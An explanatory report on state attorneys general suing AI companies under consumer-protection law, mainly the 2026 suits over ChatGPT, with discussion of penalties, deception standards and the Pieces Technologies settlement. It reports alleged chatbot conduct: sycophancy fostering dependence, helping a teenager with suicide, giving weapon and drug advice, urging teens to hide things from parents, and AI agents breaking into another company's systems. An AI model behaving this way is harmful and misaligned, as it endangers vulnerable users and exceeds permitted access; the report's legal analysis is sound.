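# State Attorneys General and the Behaviour of AI Models

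## What state attorneys general can do under consumer-protection law

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state, elected by voters in most states, who can investigate companies and sue them on the state's behalf. Much of this work relies on consumer-protection laws, which forbid businesses to deceive the public or treat it unfairly. Since 2024, attorneys general have applied these laws to companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In 2026, Florida and then eight other states sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws that long predate chatbots. The lawsuits concern the responses that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, gives users and the company's public statements about ChatGPT's safety.

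The offices that bring such cases are often small. According to Stempson's *Consumer Protection* (2018), a chapter in the attorneys general's own manual, their consumer divisions range from two to 45 people. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) values OpenAI at more than $850 billion. This difference in resources helps explain why states demand documents before they sue, pool staff, and sometimes hire private law firms, as Florida did in this case.

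### A law without a list

Lawyers call state consumer-protection laws UDAP statutes, for "unfair or deceptive acts and practices". Every state and the District of Columbia lets its attorney general enforce one, as Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (2026) explains, though their breadth and remedies vary. Most are based on the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to police business conduct. Congress worded that act broadly because sellers can invent new tricks faster than a legislature can ban them by name, and the states adopted its wording for the same reason.

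Florida's consumer-protection act dates from 1973. It bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in the conduct of any trade or commerce", along with unconscionable ones and unfair methods of competition. Judges must read the act liberally. They must also give "great weight" to how the FTC and the federal courts interpret the federal law it is modeled on, but only as those interpretations stood on July 1, 2017. Judges therefore don't have to give the same weight to anything the FTC has since concluded about chatbots. "Trade or commerce" includes providing a service "whether by sale, rental, or otherwise", so the act can apply to free chatbots. Florida also argues that users give OpenAI their data in exchange for the service.

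The act also exempts conduct that federal or state law specifically permits, and it leaves banks and insurers to their own regulators. More important for a chatbot case, it does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, so a family cannot use it to recover for a suicide. This is probably one reason only four of the ten counts in Florida's complaint rest on the UDAP statute. The others include negligence, defective design and public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public).

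### From a complaint to a courtroom

A case usually starts with consumer complaints or a news report. No office can pursue them all. Stempson lists factors for choosing among them, including the number of consumers affected, their vulnerability, the likely effect on the state's law and the publicity value of the case. A chatbot with millions of users, many of them teenagers, ranks high on all four.

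An attorney general can also issue a civil investigative demand, an order for documents or testimony, before filing suit. Florida calls it a subpoena. The attorney general needs only "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the act. The company has at least five working days to ask a judge to narrow or cancel the order, and if it refuses to comply, the state can ask a judge to compel it. That court order is a greater threat to OpenAI than Florida's penalty for evading the subpoena or destroying evidence, which is at most $5,000 plus legal costs.

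Attorneys general can demand documents before filing a suit, while private plaintiffs mostly have to sue first. This matters a great deal with an AI company, because the best evidence of what it knew (test results, staff warnings, decisions about training) is on its own servers. The Innovation Attorney, in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, reports that 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 on topics including sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

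After obtaining the documents, the attorney general can drop the matter, negotiate or sue. In Florida, the head of the office must determine in writing that a suit for damages serves the public interest before filing it. The state must also generally sue within four years of the violation. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026 in a state court in Highlands County and stated that it was bringing no claims under federal law. It cites the federal children's online privacy statute only as a standard to help show what is unfair under Florida's own act.

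The state has less to prove in court than a private plaintiff. A deceptive practice is, roughly, one likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and the state can prove that without finding anyone who was misled. Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal went further in 2019, in a case about a sham law firm that took fees from homeowners facing foreclosure. The trial judge had lifted a temporary injunction because the attorney general had not alleged "actual damages". The appeal court reinstated it, holding that the state must show that it will probably win but need not show any loss, or the irreparable harm that an ordinary litigant must show. Only a party that seeks damages has to prove them, and this includes the state when it sues for consumers' losses.

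So Florida could ask a judge to stop OpenAI from advertising ChatGPT as safe for teenagers without proving that any teenager was injured. A parent seeking compensation under the same act would have to prove a loss and its cause. It is less clear whether a consumer must also prove reliance, meaning that they believed the claim and acted on it. Jimerson Firm's *How to Prove a FDUTPA Claim and What Remedies Are Available* (2017) describes an objective test under which a consumer's own state of mind is irrelevant, but adds that some Florida courts have still required individual proof from each member of a class action. The state's complaint alleges that consumers relied on OpenAI's assurances in its fraud count, which rests on older judge-made law, but not in its deception count under the UDAP statute.

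### What a judge can order

The remedy that bears most on how a model behaves is the injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Florida's judges may place "reasonable restrictions" on a defendant's future activities, appoint a receiver, or even order a company's reorganisation. Florida has requested two milder orders, one against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and another against collecting data from children under 13 without notifying their parents and getting the parents' verifiable consent. An injunction binds the defendant but not its competitors. OpenAI has objected to this, telling reporters that it wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

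Attorneys general can also seek restitution, which returns to consumers what they paid, and disgorgement, which takes from the company what it gained. Florida has asked for both, but may have trouble getting restitution. In *Outreach Housing, LLC v. Office of the Attorney General* (2017), a state appeals court rejected an award based on what consumers had paid, because the act limits the attorney general to consumers' actual damages. This limit may make little difference in a chatbot case, since people who use the free version have no fees to recover.

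That leaves civil penalties, which punish the company and go to the state. Florida's maximum is $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The maximum rises to $15,000 if the practice victimises people aged 60 or over or people with a substantial mental impairment, or targets military families. There is no higher maximum for children in general, although much of the case concerns them. A judge may waive the penalty if the company has already compensated consumers in full. If the company made an honest error despite reasonable procedures to avoid it, the act limits what the state can recover to the company's unjust gain. An AI developer with a serious testing programme would presumably try that defence.

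### What counts as one violation

The total penalty depends on what the $10,000 figure is multiplied by. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot company ran 12 advertisements in Florida calling its product safe for teenagers, and 200,000 Florida users saw them. Those users held 10 million conversations with the chatbot, of which 3,000 contained dangerous advice.

| One violation is... | Number (invented) | Maximum penalty |
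|---|---|---|
| an advertisement | 12 | $120,000 |
| a conversation with dangerous advice | 3,000 | $30 million |
| a user who saw the advertisements | 200,000 | $2 billion |
| any conversation with those users | 10 million | $100 billion |

Depending on how violations are counted, the penalty for the same conduct could be negligible or more than almost any company could pay. The legal theory narrows the choice of unit somewhat. If the wrong is a false advertisement, the natural units are the advertisement and the people it reached; if the wrong is what the chatbot said, counting harmful conversations makes more sense. Florida's general penalty section does not specify the unit. The legislature did specify one in the same act's section on discrimination by cable and video companies, where each person affected is a separate violation. A defendant could argue that the omission in the general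 section was deliberate. Florida's complaint against OpenAI requests "up to $10,000 per violation" without defining the unit.

Juries and judges elsewhere have had to decide how to count violations. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had misled the public about the safety of its platforms and engaged in unconscionable practices. The state proposed counting every teenage user. According to MLex, this meant multiplying New Mexico's $5,000 maximum by two counts and 208,700 teenagers, for a total of a little over $2 billion. Meta complained that it had learned of the request only that weekend. The jurors accepted the maximum and the two counts but cut the number of users to 37,500, which gives $375 million, as KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reports. One juror told The Durango Herald that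 the number was a compromise, and it is hard to see how a company could have predicted it.

In California's case against Johnson & Johnson over surgical mesh, the trial judge counted violations by communication rather than by person. He found 153,351 violations of one statute and 121,844 of another, and set the penalty at $1,250 each, for a total of nearly $344 million, according to Justia's summary of *California v. Johnson & Johnson*. The count included sales representatives' private talks with doctors. On appeal, the court removed $42 million because the state had no adequate evidence of those talks, leaving a penalty of $302 million, according to Mealey's *Panel Strikes $42M From Nearly $344M Verdict Against J&J* (2022). A chatbot company that keeps transcripts would find it harder to argue that the state lacks evidence of its conversations.

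Businesses have a fair complaint about these penalties. Johnson & Johnson (2022) argued in a petition to the US Supreme Court that it had no fair notice of penalties on such a scale, some of them for materials that the state had not proved ever reached a consumer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* in the same litigation proposed that, where advertising is a process, violations should be counted by consumer rather than by communication. That rule would have helped a company whose representatives repeatedly visited the same doctors, but it would do little for one that showed a dozen advertisements to millions of people.

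### Letters, assurances and consent judgments

Few of these cases reach a jury. The documents that end or prevent them vary greatly in legal force, and the weakest is the warning letter. Attorneys general often write jointly to a company or an industry to say what they expect. These letters are not binding, but they can still work. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions* describes a joint letter that urged Facebook to give up a version of Instagram for children. Facebook dropped the plan, although federal officials were also pressing the company. A letter may also matter later, because a company that has received one will struggle to claim that it could not have known its conduct was unfair.

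An assurance of voluntary compliance is a signed promise that the attorney general accepts in place of a lawsuit. The company may agree to pay money and change its practices. In Florida, the assurance is not evidence that the company did anything wrong before. If the company breaks the promise, the state still has to go to court, but the breach counts as prima facie evidence of a violation, so the state wins on that point unless the company rebuts it.

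To obtain a consent judgment, the state files a complaint, often on the same day as the settlement, and a judge enters the agreed terms as a court order. A company that disobeys the order is in contempt, and the state does not have to prove that the underlying conduct was deceptive or unfair. This makes a consent judgment much stronger than a settlement without a court order when the company is promising how a model will behave, because it might be tempted to revisit that promise with each new version.

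### Many states at once

Attorneys general have run joint consumer cases since a settlement with General Motors in the late 1970s, and by 2021 they were concluding about 25 to 35 multistate settlements a year. These cases require no minimum number of states. One or more lead states do most of the work with help from an executive committee, while the other states contribute less and share in the result. *Attorneys General Revisit the State of Multistates* (Rabkin, Singer and Chun, 2022) reports that Brian Frosh, then Maryland's attorney general, called the arrangement a "force multiplier" for offices with limited resources. Defendants may like it too, because they can settle with all the participating states at once.

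Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General NAAG About Consumer Protection* notes that the National Association of Attorneys General is a nonpartisan association. It trains staff and helps offices coordinate, but the power to sue stays with each attorney general, who gets it from that state's legislature and cannot enforce another state's UDAP statute. Even a joint settlement therefore usually requires a separate filing in each state's courts, unless a federal agency has joined or there is another reason to be in federal court.

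Each order legally applies only within its own state, but matching orders from many states can in effect set a national rule. After a 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax exposed the data of nearly 150 million people, fifty attorneys general obtained a $425 million fund for consumers, $175 million for the states, and changes to the company's security procedures nationwide.

The eight states that sued OpenAI have so far coordinated only in part. They all filed on October 14, 2026, but Levy reports that each sued separately in its own state's courts, so OpenAI must answer each suit separately.

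## The cases brought against AI companies so far

At least eleven states have sued OpenAI. Texas and California followed the first nine in October and November 2026. No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT behaved as the states allege or whether OpenAI misled anyone about its behaviour. The complaints set out what the attorneys general think they can prove, and some of the evidence they cite is weaker than their public statements suggest.

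States had pursued other AI companies earlier. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over the company's claims about the accuracy of its software, which summarises patient records for hospitals. In June 2025 Utah sued Snap, alleging, among other things, that Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, gave young users harmful advice. In January 2026 California began investigating xAI after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent.

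The earlier case most like the OpenAI cases is Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies, also filed in January 2026. The company's service, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented characters. Kentucky sued in Franklin Circuit Court under its consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, alleging that the characters encouraged self-harm and exposed children to sexual content. By then the company had stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with the characters.

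### Florida's complaint

Florida's ten-count complaint of June 1 is more than 80 pages long, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The defendants are five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production, and wants to hold him personally liable.

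The deception claims depend on what OpenAI told the public. Florida points to a LinkedIn post about keeping teenagers "safe by default", and to advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business. Other posts promoted ChatGPT for managing health. Altman described GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida says the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

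Florida contrasts these statements with what ChatGPT allegedly did. Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him that he could safely combine kratom, a herbal supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. Florida also cites a study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, which found that laypeople using AI got a wrong diagnosis about as often as people who tried to diagnose themselves. Two participants described very similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. The AI correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. As Florida describes it, the study is better evidence that OpenAI oversold ChatGPT than that ChatGPT left people worse off, since people did about as badly without AI.

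The allegations about suicide centre on Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died after long conversations with ChatGPT. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told him it "won't try to talk you out of your feelings", discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to stop him, and wrote a suicide note for him. Florida also alleges that a gunman who killed two people and injured six at Florida State University in 2025 had asked ChatGPT how many deaths would make him notorious, and that minutes before the attack ChatGPT explained how to operate his handgun. ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI claiming its downplaying safety issues* (2026) reports that the state has a separate criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in the shooting.

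Florida's claims about delusions rely on a Washington Post review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. In one, ChatGPT called school shootings "a perfect tool for the deep state".

Florida blames much of this on ChatGPT's design. OpenAI built ChatGPT to sound human and gave it a memory of past conversations that was on by default. Florida says this memory and the model's sycophancy win users' trust and keep them talking, which also gives OpenAI more of their personal data. Of all the allegations, this one bears most directly on how a model should behave, because a judge could order OpenAI to change a design but could hardly order it never to give a bad answer.

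### How strong Florida's evidence is

Much of the evidence is second-hand. Florida claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for what a party believes but has not confirmed. Its accounts of Nelson, Raine and the gunman's conversations repeat allegations from private lawsuits.

Several of the studies are not specifically about ChatGPT. Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, presented chatbots with the plans of fictional troubled teenagers. In 90% of cases they supported a depressed girl who wanted to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact. That figure combines results from a range of chatbots, so it does not show how ChatGPT did. Florida also cites a four-week study from the MIT Media Lab, in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier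 and more emotionally dependent on chatbots. That is a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a more relevant test, in which its researchers posed as teenagers in conversations with ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning, then a detailed, personalised plan for drug use, severe dieting or self-injury. The results support Florida's claim that ChatGPT is unsafe for teenagers. They cannot show how often real teenagers get such replies, though OpenAI's own records could.

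The 42 attorneys general who subpoenaed OpenAI in June, reportedly led by New York and California, may already be getting those records. They have not announced a joint suit. A bipartisan group of attorneys general had already written to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others in December 2025 to demand better safeguards on chatbots, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025).

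### The eight suits of October 14

Eight states went ahead with their own suits. Seven have Republican attorneys general, and Arizona's is a Democrat. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) contrasts this group with the 42 attorneys general in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Meta's agreement to settle with nearly every state two months earlier probably also influenced the timing of the suits.

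The table covers all eleven states. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) is the source for the courts in the October 14 suits, and *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) is the source for the Iowa, Kansas and Nebraska statutes.

| State | Filed in 2026 | Court | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June 1 | Highlands County Circuit Court | Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act; negligence, strict liability, fraud, public nuisance |
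| Arizona | October 14 | Maricopa County Superior Court | Consumer-protection law |
| Arkansas | October 14 | Faulkner County Circuit Court | Consumer-protection law |
| Idaho | October 14 | Ada County District Court | Consumer-protection law |
| Iowa | October 14 | Polk County District Court | Consumer Fraud Act |
| Kansas | October 14 | Shawnee County District Court | Consumer Protection Act |
| Montana | October 14 | Lewis and Clark County District Court | Consumer-protection and privacy law |
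| Nebraska | October 14 | Buffalo County District Court | Consumer Protection Act; Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act; Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act |
| West Virginia | October 14 | Mason County Circuit Court | Consumer-protection law |
| Texas | October 23 | Collin County District Court | Deceptive Trade Practices Act; children's online safety act |
| California | November 16 | San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair competition law; public nuisance |

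The October 14 suits mainly accuse OpenAI of calling harmful products safe, especially when addressing parents. As evidence of deception, the states cite OpenAI's largely abandoned non-profit status, the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app, and a pledge, which they say it broke, to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Bernard and Hendrix add that the complaints draw on whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI should have known of the dangers but still rushed out successive releases with too little testing.

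The eight states allege much the same behaviour as Florida does in its complaint. They say that ChatGPT has assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice, and encouraged paranoia and delusions. They treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of making users dependent. According to Levy, Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities.

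The eight states making the same allegations share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in their complaints, so their agreement is not strong corroboration. The suits also draw on some of the same private cases as Florida's. Iowa's petition, for instance, cites parents who say that ChatGPT told their teenage son he could safely take a fatal combination of drugs (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Their account may well be true, but its appearance in several complaints does not make it more likely.

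The suits differ in a few of their claims. Montana brings a claim under its privacy law over the collection of personal data, and Nebraska uses a statute on how companies design online services for children. Iowa has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Iowa had also led a letter from 15 states in August after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

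All eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). They also want OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works for young users and to give up the profits it made from children, as 1430 KASI's *Eight States File Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

### Texas and California

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman nine days later. Its petition has two counts, one under the state's UDAP statute and one under a law meant to protect children online, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). Texas alleges that ChatGPT promotes self-harm, works unreliably, and "falsely represents itself as having human emotions" to win users' trust. It also alleges that OpenAI offers content unsuitable for children without adequately checking users' ages. Texas reuses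 some of Florida's wording, and both states attribute OpenAI's growth to "a web of deceit".

Texas is seeking a ban on ChatGPT for minors, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and independent safety reviews, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). The reviews could also affect adults, because the reviewers would presumably examine the models that everyone uses.

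Ken Paxton, the attorney general who brought the suit, was running for the US Senate, and *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) notes that Elon Musk, who competes with OpenAI, was supporting his campaign. This is a reason to read the petition sceptically, but it does not make the petition wrong. Arizona's Democratic attorney general, who has no reported tie of this kind, makes similar allegations.

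The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, by contrast, concerns the Hugging Face attack and the safeguards in OpenAI's research environment, not what ChatGPT told its users. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to make OpenAI change its business practices. California is reportedly helping to lead the investigation of OpenAI, but it has not yet sued over the chatbot's behaviour towards consumers.

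The remaining ten suits concern ChatGPT's behaviour with users. All of them include allegations about self-harm and a design that wins users' trust. Florida and the October 14 group also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and helped with violence.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI has publicly responded that it has already built much of what the states want. It says many other AI products lack its "industry-leading age-specific protections", but concedes that no system can be perfect. It introduced parental controls in September 2025 and, in August 2026, ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger guardrails. According to Levy, OpenAI says that the teenage version has safeguards to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content, that ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions, and that outside experts review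 its policies and the model's behaviour.

Some of the states' rhetoric is hard to defend. West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, said that "there are no guardrails" for conversations about suicide or school shootings, but some of the complaints describe guardrails, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's researchers usually got a warning first. The more careful charge is that the protections are weak and easy to get around. Florida says, for example, that parental controls work only if a family links its accounts, which OpenAI does not require, and that even then parents receive alerts only in "limited situations".

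There is a similar dispute over users' ages. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over and that anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 use it in that state alone, and that the free version had no age check when the state sued in June. Both could be true if OpenAI did not enforce its rules. ChatGPT for Teens has come out since Florida sued. New safeguards do not excuse earlier conduct, but they could weaken the case for an injunction.

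OpenAI also says that nearly nine in ten of the teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day. These figures suggest that most teenage use is ordinary. But they are little help in assessing the cases in the complaints, because a teenager can use ChatGPT for both homework and companionship, and the average can be low even if a small number of teenagers use it very heavily.

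The company also argues that rules should cover the whole industry. The states reply that they cannot wait for such rules. Kris Kobach, the Kansas attorney general, said that Congress had deliberated about AI for more than a year while OpenAI harmed people in his state. Nebraska's Mike Hilgers said that the United States must win the race for AI but that companies may not deceive customers along the way. Opsahl reports that Iowa's Brenna Bird quoted Altman's remark to Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and answered that attorneys general "refuse to accept that". There is also a practical reason to begin with OpenAI, since ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, according to the lawsuits.

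### What the courts have done

The main ruling so far concerns which court should hear Florida's case. OpenAI tried to keep the case away from a state jury, Tom's Hardware reports in *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, and it went to federal court. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent it back in September. Florida had prepared for this dispute by disclaiming any federal claim in its complaint. The ruling should encourage other states that sued under their own laws, although federal judges elsewhere do not have to follow it. It did not address whether the allegations are true.

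Later that month Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. This went much further than the June complaint, which had asked for orders on misrepresentation and children's data. OpenAI could largely obey those orders by changing its marketing and sign-up process in Florida. A condition on developing models would be harder to confine to one state, because OpenAI does not train a separate model for Floridians.

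The other state cases are at an earlier stage, and any of them could produce a ruling that conflicts with Florida's. The first findings about particular deaths may come from private cases instead. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law had helped file a dozen suits against OpenAI in California before October, and it added four more on the day the eight states filed theirs. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the California courts have combined many of them into a single proceeding.

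## When a claim about an AI model is deceptive

Most of the suits against OpenAI accuse it of deception, and the judges who hear them will probably start from a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to a congressional committee. The agency had decided deception cases for decades without a single definition of deception. The letter provided one, though two commissioners dissented.

Under the FTC's test, a company deceives when it makes a statement, leaves something out or follows a practice that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. The statement, omission or practice must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people choose or how they use a product. Florida's Supreme Court uses nearly the same words, as the Florida Attorney General notes in the complaint against OpenAI. The FTC letter that sets out the test predates July 2017, so Florida's judges must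 give it great weight.

A reading of an advertisement can be reasonable even if most people would not share it, and misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough to make the advertisement deceptive. Companies are not responsible for every foolish reading, such as the FTC's example of a person who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Judges look at the overall impression, so an accurate sentence in small print may not correct a false headline.

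State courts have largely followed the FTC. In *State of Washington v. Living Essentials, LLC* (2019), the Washington Court of Appeals upheld a penalty of about $2.2 million against the makers of 5-Hour Energy, a caffeinated drink. The state had to prove a deceptive act in trade that affected the public interest. As in Florida, it did not have to find anyone who had been misled or harmed. It also did not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. An AI company can therefore be liable for saying its model is safe, even if it sincerely believes the claim.

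States differ on whether a claim must be material to be deceptive. In *Young v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A.* (2020), the Washington Supreme Court disagreed with a lower court that had required materiality. According to Tyson & Mendes' *Liberally Construed Elements of the Consumer Protection Act*, the Supreme Court thought the lower court had mistaken a sufficient condition for a necessary one.

### Puffery, half-truths and missing evidence

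Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that ordinary consumers do not take it seriously, and the FTC generally leaves it alone. A company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" argued that this was puffery, but the FTC disagreed because the phrase reinforced other exaggerated claims that the antenna was superior. Sam Altman's "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" is a similar case. Buyers would not expect actual experts, but they could reasonably take "Ph.D. level" as a claim about how often the answers are right.

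A half-truth is harder to defend than a boast. One 5-Hour Energy advertisement said that the company had asked over 3,000 doctors to review the drink, and that over 73% of those who did would recommend a low-calorie energy supplement to healthy patients who already used such supplements. The trial judge found the statistics literally true, but viewers thought that most doctors would recommend 5-Hour Energy itself, which the doctors had not said. An AI company could mislead people in the same way by advertising that its chatbot passed 98% of safety tests when none of them involved a long conversation with a distressed teenager.

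A factual claim also implies that the company has evidence for it, and a separate FTC policy statement requires companies to have that evidence before they advertise. A company that says "tests prove" something must have those tests. If an ad doesn't cite particular evidence, the company still needs a "reasonable basis" for the claim. What counts as reasonable depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable. For claims about health and safety, the FTC has generally demanded "competent and reliable scientific evidence".

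A state can therefore challenge a claim by proving it false or by showing that the company had no adequate grounds for it. The second route usually takes less work, because the state can demand the company's test results and see what is missing. It may be less reliable in some state courts than before the FTC. The Washington judges upheld the 5-Hour Energy ruling partly because the trial judge had also weighed later studies and had not treated the lack of earlier evidence as deceptive in itself.

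### "Safe for teens"

OpenAI's post about keeping teenagers "safe by default" is plainly a representation, and the FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material. Proving that the post was likely to mislead is the hardest part, because the parties will disagree about what "safe" means. Many parents would take it to mean that the chatbot will not help a child plan self-harm, even if the child asks several times, though few would take it to mean that nothing can ever go wrong.

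A state could use a survey to show how parents read the claim, then ask what tests OpenAI had done before making it. In an old case about tyres, the FTC said it had required "scrupulous accuracy" in safety advertising. If OpenAI had good tests showing that harmful replies to teenagers were very rare, the claim might not be found deceptive, despite the dreadful conversations in the complaints. If it had only tested short exchanges, the claim would be hard to defend.

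When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The FTC has long held that children are less able than adults to recognise an exaggeration. This may help the states less than they expect, because mostly adults would read a reassuring post on LinkedIn, and a judge would probably ask how a reasonable parent would read it. The reasonable teenager standard better suits advertisements aimed at teenagers, or what the chatbot says to them.

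A company can be liable for deceptive claims even when its audience is knowledgeable. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the California Court of Appeal judged the company's statements about surgical mesh mainly from the viewpoint of doctors, who know far more about mesh than parents know about language models. Tushnet (2022), a law professor, notes that several of the company's witnesses, including surgical specialists, had not known about complications that the company had known about since launch.

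The same case may help OpenAI avoid an injunction. According to Severson & Werson, the trial judge refused to grant one because the litigation had already made the risks of mesh widely known. OpenAI could make a similar argument after a year of headlines about ChatGPT and teenagers, but that argument would not protect it from penalties for earlier claims.

### The Pieces Technologies settlement

The best example of a state challenging a numerical claim is Texas's September 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company. Pieces sold hospitals software that used generative AI to summarise patients' condition and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's press release on the settlement (2024).

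Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) adds that Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or one per 100,000. Texas alleged that advertising these rates violated its UDAP statute. The attorney general worded his criticism cautiously, saying that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals", and he gave no error rate of his own when he announced the settlement.

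Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance. This is more formal than a private promise in Texas, because the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Voluntary Compliance* section requires the state to file it with a district court for approval. The statute allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) confirms that the company paid nothing.

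Pieces agreed to disclose what any metric in its marketing means and how it calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor to measure its products and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. It also agreed not to mislead customers about how accurate its products are or how it tests them.

Pieces must also give every customer documentation, whether or not it advertises any numbers, covering the kinds of data and models behind each product, its intended use, the training staff need, its known limitations and the misuses that could make errors or harm more likely. It must give hospitals enough information to watch for patterns of inaccurate output. These terms do not require the software to reach a particular level of accuracy.

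The duties last five years, but Pieces can ask the state to end them after one year. The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing". It also stood by its hallucination rate and said the press release misrepresented the agreement. No judge ruled on the dispute, so the case shows what Texas was willing to allege and the terms one fairly small company accepted.

### How many tests a number needs

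The numerical claim is the easiest of the four to interpret but one of the hardest to prove false. It's worth working out how much evidence Pieces would have needed.

Suppose the true rate is exactly one severe error in 100,000 summaries, so that "less than one" is narrowly false. The chance that any one summary has no severe errors is 0.99999, and the chance that *n* summaries in a row have none is 0.99999 to the power *n*. For 100,000 summaries this is 37%, so a company that checked that many and found no severe errors could easily have been lucky. The chance is 13.5% for 200,000 summaries and falls below 5% only at 299,572.

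Pieces advertised an error rate below one in 100,000. A company needs about 300,000 error-free cases to support that claim with 95% confidence, the level that Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards* recommends for test results. This figure comes from what statisticians call the rule of three, which divides three by the error rate to be ruled out. By the same rule, 10,000 error-free cases support a claim of about one error in 3,300, which is some 30 times weaker than what Pieces advertised.

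If the testers find any errors, the company needs more cases.

| Severe errors found | Cases needed to support "less than 1 in 100,000" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces had recently announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. A sample of 300,000 would be under 6% of that output. At the advertised rate, the 5.4 million would contain fewer than about 54 severe errors. But somebody would have to compare each sampled summary with the patient's record. At five minutes each, a clinician would need 25,000 hours to check 300,000, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

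A company would use software to check the results, but the software will miss some errors. If it catches only half of the severe errors, the company needs 600,000 clean results instead of 300,000. The sample must also resemble the patients the hospitals treat, and the company needs to test the model again after any substantial change.

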